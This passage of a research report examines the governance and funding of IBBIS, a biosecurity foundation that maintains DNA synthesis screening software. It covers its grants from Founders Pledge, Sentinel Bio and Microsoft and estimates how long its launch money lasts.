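Jaime Yassif, who led NTI's work on IBBIS, no longer runs NTI's biological programme, and Jake Jordan is now its vice president. According to an August 2026 NTI profile, Jordan returned in March 2026, having been a senior director from 2018 to 2020, when NTI and the World Economic Forum drew up the plan for the screening tool. Any influence NTI had through Yassif's working relationship with Millett has probably weakened, unless she has a seat on IBBIS's board.

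Longterm Wiki lists no current NTI post for any of the IBBIS staff it names, and it records no joint programme with NTI since the launch. That is some evidence of separation, but one organisation can steer another without sharing staff or programmes. A founder that chooses the first directors can pick people who already agree with it, and may then never need to instruct them. If those directors choose their own successors, they can preserve that outlook for years. This would be legal, and the supervisor would have no reason to object as long as the money went to the purpose in the deed.

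Independence from NTI would also not make IBBIS answerable to the people its work affects. Using its software or receiving its advice does not give a DNA company or a government a vote on the board. If they dislike a decision, they can stop using the tool or maintain their own version of the open code. These options are a check on IBBIS while screening is voluntary, but they would be weaker if governments wrote its guidance into law, because companies would then have to follow rules that an unelected foundation had helped to draft.

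## Who has paid for IBBIS, from the launch money to 2026

Founders Pledge and Sentinel Bio account for nearly all the gifts to IBBIS whose size is public. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that helps entrepreneurs give money away, supplied $3 million to start IBBIS. Sentinel Bio has since paid for particular projects. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of NTI's biological work, does not appear as a donor to IBBIS itself.

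### The launch grant

At the Munich launch in February 2024, NTI said only that it had secured money from philanthropic donors for the initial operating costs. Yang later wrote in *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants* that NTI approached Founders Pledge in 2023 with the idea of a new independent organisation, and that Founders Pledge "seeded" IBBIS with a $3 million grant. Longterm Wiki reports the same sum but cites a Founders Pledge page that doesn't contain it. Yang's article is better evidence because Yang works on communications for Founders Pledge's research team.

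It is less clear whose money this was, because Founders Pledge manages some funds itself and also advises members who give their own money. A colleague who reposted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum added that many of the ten grants came from members it advised, but did not say which. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* shows that its fund for global catastrophic risks had granted $3,573,260 in total by the end of 2025. That includes $1,676,315 granted in 2025, when IBBIS was not among the recipients. The fund's grants in all earlier years therefore came to about $1.9 million, so at least $1.1 million of the $3 million must have come from somewhere else, most likely from members. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* credits the fund with "targeted grants" to IBBIS, which suggests that both the fund and members contributed.

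It is also unclear who received the money. Yang doesn't say when the donors paid. IBBIS did not legally exist until June 2024, so any earlier payment had to go to another organisation, presumably NTI, which could have spent some of it on the launch and passed on the rest. NTI's US tax returns could only partly help, because the public form for grants abroad shows the region, purpose and amount but not the recipient's name. Neither Yang's article nor NTI's launch statement shows whether NTI added its own money.

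### Why Founders Pledge backed it

Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science* recommends unrestricted funding to help IBBIS launch and to cover its first three years, but does not suggest a sum. Founders Pledge probably wrote the assessment between mid-2023 and early 2024, since it uses June 2023 forecasts of DNA costs and describes Millett as a current fellow of the Oxford institute that closed in April 2024.

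They give two main reasons for their confidence. NTI's biological programme, which Founders Pledge already recommended to donors, had incubated IBBIS. After interviewing experts and policymakers, the researchers also believed that IBBIS would give priority to the most extreme biological risks. They based this partly on Millett's career and on what they call his "seminal" 2017 article about extinction, written with Andrew Snyder-Beattie.

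These are reasons to trust the people involved, since IBBIS had no results to judge yet, which is normal for a start-up grant. But the reasons overlap, because NTI had chosen Millett, and a donor who trusted NTI's judgement would naturally trust its choice of director.

A cost-effectiveness calculation would not have helped much. The formula in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's article, with the most cautious of their laboratory estimates, puts the $3 million grant at less than $100,000 per life-year if it removes just two billionths of the century's extinction risk. Almost any pandemic project would meet that threshold, so a donor has to choose on other grounds.

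Unrestricted funding mattered because IBBIS can spend it on salaries, software maintenance or an auditor, which donors rarely choose to fund separately. Most of its later gifts were for specific purposes.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to NTI

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded NTI's biological work for years before IBBIS existed. The table draws on the funder's grant pages, NTI's announcement of the second grant, and Longterm Wiki's copy of the fifth.

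| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | $6 million over three years | NTI's biosecurity programme |
| Probably November 2018 | $1.9 million over three years | New projects on catastrophic biological risks, under Jaime Yassif |
| February 2020 | $8 million over three years | NTI's biosecurity programme |
| May 2020 | $500,000 | COVID-19 work |
| December 2021 | $1.25 million over two years | Catastrophic biological risks |
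| After December 2021 | $7,831,500 over three years | Catastrophic biological risks, including the safety of gene synthesis |

The six grants come to about $25.5 million, more than eight times the launch grant to IBBIS. Only the last has a visible connection to DNA screening. Open Philanthropy intended it partly for "efforts to safeguard gene synthesis globally", when NTI was still building the Common Mechanism or had just finished it. The money therefore probably helped pay for software that IBBIS later took over, but it was not a grant to IBBIS, and Open Philanthropy does not mention IBBIS in its descriptions of any of the six grants.

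There is also no sign of a direct grant from Open Philanthropy. Its grants database, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, includes a run of 25 awards from roughly 2023 to 2025. None went to IBBIS, though one gave $450,000 to Brown University's Pandemic Center, a partner in IBBIS's fellowship programme. The run covers only part of the funder's giving, so it can't rule out a grant at another time. IBBIS's description of its recent fundraising does not mention Open Philanthropy either.

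Open Philanthropy had funded Millett's work before, however. Longterm Wiki's *iGEM — Biological Weapons Convention Verification Project* records $300,000 to iGEM over two years for a project he led on how to check whether countries comply with the convention.

The people involved knew each other well. Yassif investigated the 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy, according to its *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support*. She then joined NTI to carry out the projects that the $1.9 million paid for, as NTI announced. Snyder-Beattie, Millett's co-author, investigated the $8 million grant of 2020, and Open Philanthropy published his role. Such ties are common in a field with few specialists and few funders. But several endorsements of NTI, Millett and IBBIS come from this small circle, so an outsider should not treat each one as independent.

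### Sentinel Bio and the industry's fees

Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund, is now IBBIS's main source of new money. In 2024, when it was about to launch, it joined NTI in a pledge to build biosecurity into decisions about research funding. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* lists Sentinel Bio as a founding signatory.

*Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*, IBBIS's 2026 appeal on the charitable funding website Manifund, reports that Sentinel Bio made a grant in July 2025 that began with $36,000. Sentinel Bio also promised to match industry payments into the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, up to $175,000. By the time of the appeal, IBBIS had claimed more than 80% of the match, or over $140,000. A second grant followed in May 2026, but IBBIS has not published the amount.

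Both Sentinel Bio grants mainly support this consortium's work on dangerous sequences, along with IBBIS's policy advocacy and its work on international standards. Apart from small contributions to overheads, they don't pay for developing the Common Mechanism, IBBIS's best-known product, or for getting companies to use it, so that work has had to rely on other money.

IBBIS's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)*, another appeal from 2026, describes a consortium of over 30 member organisations, including the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, every major supplier of screening tools and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Members together pay more than $100,000 a year, while over 40 expert advisers pay nothing. The consortium has classified over 1.1 million sequences. Founders Pledge's core funding also supported the work in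 2026.

Fees show that companies value the work enough to pay for it, but they also create a conflict of interest. A longer list of dangerous sequences gives DNA companies more flagged orders to investigate, and some of these companies belong to the association that sits in the consortium. Because of the matching grant, IBBIS would lose more than the fee if a paying member left. Unpaid advisers offer some protection, as do competing suppliers, who can check each other's claims.

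Sentinel Bio's influence goes beyond its grants. IBBIS's appeal for the consortium lists Tessa Alexanian, who led work on the Common Mechanism, as "transitioning to Sentinel Bio". She is almost certainly the "Tessa" who signed Sentinel Bio's plans in November. In both appeals, IBBIS justifies its work by citing a strategy for the field that Sentinel Bio, its main recent donor, produced with the Institute for Progress, a think tank. IBBIS also adopts the strategy's 80% target for 2030. The target may well be sensible, but Sentinel Bio also put money into the modelling behind it.

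### Microsoft's endowment

Microsoft gave IBBIS money on different terms. In October 2025 its researchers published work on weaknesses in DNA screening but held back some of the data and code, which others could misuse. IBBIS looks after this material. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, scientists who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement that requires confidentiality.

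Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and distributing the material and running the programme "in perpetuity", but did not publish the amount. An endowment that pays out 4% a year has to be 25 times the yearly cost, so a hypothetical programme costing $50,000 a year would need $1.25 million. The real programme may be much cheaper.

This is the only gift to IBBIS that its donor intended to last indefinitely, and it comes with an equally long-lasting duty. If IBBIS cannot continue, another trusted organisation is to take over the material. This protects the data but not the rest of IBBIS, which cannot use money for running an archive to pay its programmers.

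### How far $3 million goes

IBBIS's two appeals contain budgets for single projects but no accounts or budget for the whole foundation, so estimating how long the launch grant could last requires several assumptions. Suppose IBBIS has had 12 full-time staff since February 2024 (the ten people on Longterm Wiki's list, plus deputy director O'Neil Hamilton and a new partnerships and adoption lead). Suppose also that the $3 million was its only income and that NTI spent none of it before the launch.

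IBBIS's project budgets give some idea of the cost per person. For the consortium, IBBIS asks for at least $162,500 to maintain its resources through 2027. If members add $100,000 in fees and the team stays at about three and a half full-time posts, the combined funding works out to about $75,000 per post. Hiring the adoption lead for a year costs about $190,000, but that includes travel, marketing and overheads.

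| Cost per person per year | Yearly cost of 12 staff | How long $3 million lasts | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | $900,000 | 3 years 4 months | June 2027 |
| $100,000 | $1.2 million | 2 years 6 months | August 2026 |
| $150,000 | $1.8 million | 1 year 8 months | October 2025 |

The bottom row is almost certainly too pessimistic, because Founders Pledge's money was still supporting IBBIS in 2026. Twelve full-time staff from the first day is also too many, since some are fellows or part-time and others joined later. With an average of eight full-time posts at $100,000 each, the grant would last until November 2027, so it was about the right size for the three years Founders Pledge had in mind, with little to spare.

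Sentinel Bio's 2025 grant changes this only slightly. Even the maximum of $211,000 would fund an organisation that costs $1.2 million a year for only about two months. The May 2026 grant could make a much larger difference.

### Gifts for a free tool

There is a good argument for funding screening software with donations. A DNA company bears the cost of screening, but everyone benefits when an attack is prevented, so companies left to themselves will tend to spend too little on it. Charging for the software would deter small firms in particular. Because IBBIS publishes its code, its work would also remain available if its funding ended.

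But users of a free tool bring in no income, and they send questions, bug reports and requests for help. Someone also has to keep the databases current. IBBIS has four people working on the software, some of them part-time, and until 2026 it had nobody working full-time on persuading companies to adopt it.

IBBIS reported in autumn 2026 that adoption takes a median of seven months from first contact, and that every organisation on its list of recent successes had met IBBIS staff in person. Its quarterly update gives only percentages, but they are consistent with a list of prospects and users that grew from 28 organisations to 34, with the Chinese ones rising from three to six. The number of users rose by 25%, which IBBIS attributes partly to a low starting point. On a list that short, this probably means one or two new users. At that pace, a $190,000 campaign would cost roughly $24,000 to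 $48,000 per new user. That would be cheap if the user were a supplier like the Chinese company that has just finished testing the software and sells in over 100 countries, but expensive if it were a firm with a handful of customers.

Charging for support with the tool would bring in money from companies that can afford it, but would put IBBIS in competition with the commercial suppliers in its own consortium. A government could easily cover the whole budget, but its funding could damage the neutrality that was one reason for building the tool outside government. Philanthropy avoids both problems but depends on a few people's continued interest.

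That dependence need not involve pressure. If Sentinel Bio funds standards and advocacy because it thinks they matter most, IBBIS will do more of both. The board remains legally free to set priorities, but it can act on them only with unrestricted money. More donors would help if they made their decisions independently. A dozen Founders Pledge members who all follow the same recommendation would add little more independence than a single donor.

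### When the launch money ends

Three years from IBBIS's launch ends in February 2027, or in June counting from its registration. IBBIS expects demand for screening to rise around then. When it wrote its adoption appeal, new US requirements were due in October 2026, a California bill could take effect in January 2027, and it thought the EU would probably follow early that year. It estimated a roughly 15% chance that none of these would be strict enough to make companies adopt screening.

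The consortium has the most pressing deadline because its funding lasts until the end of 2026. IBBIS says that without new money it would then have to slow the work. IBBIS set out three budgets for 2027. It could have technical standards ready by the middle of the year with $539,800, or by late in the year with $305,500. The minimum of $162,500 would keep the work going at a slower pace. The appeal had no bids on Manifund in the second half of 2026, though IBBIS had also posted it on another funding site.

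The adoption campaign has done better, raising enough for IBBIS to hire the partnerships and adoption lead but not enough to guarantee a full year. IBBIS says it could use up to $265,000. Together the two projects need between about $350,000 and $805,000. Neither sum covers the director, most of the programmers or the work on international standards.

Founders Pledge could afford to renew its support. Its catastrophic risks fund held about $7.5 million in December 2025, and Founders Pledge wants to use the fund for larger, longer-term bets on institutions. But the fund's 2025 grants went mostly to diplomacy between the great powers and to AI, and the members who probably gave much of the original $3 million would each have to decide whether to give again. Sentinel Bio has plans for DNA screening that run to 2030, so it is the more likely source of money for the consortium and the standards.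 The Common Mechanism fits either donor's current priorities less well, and without unrestricted money IBBIS would have to find someone willing to pay specifically to maintain it.
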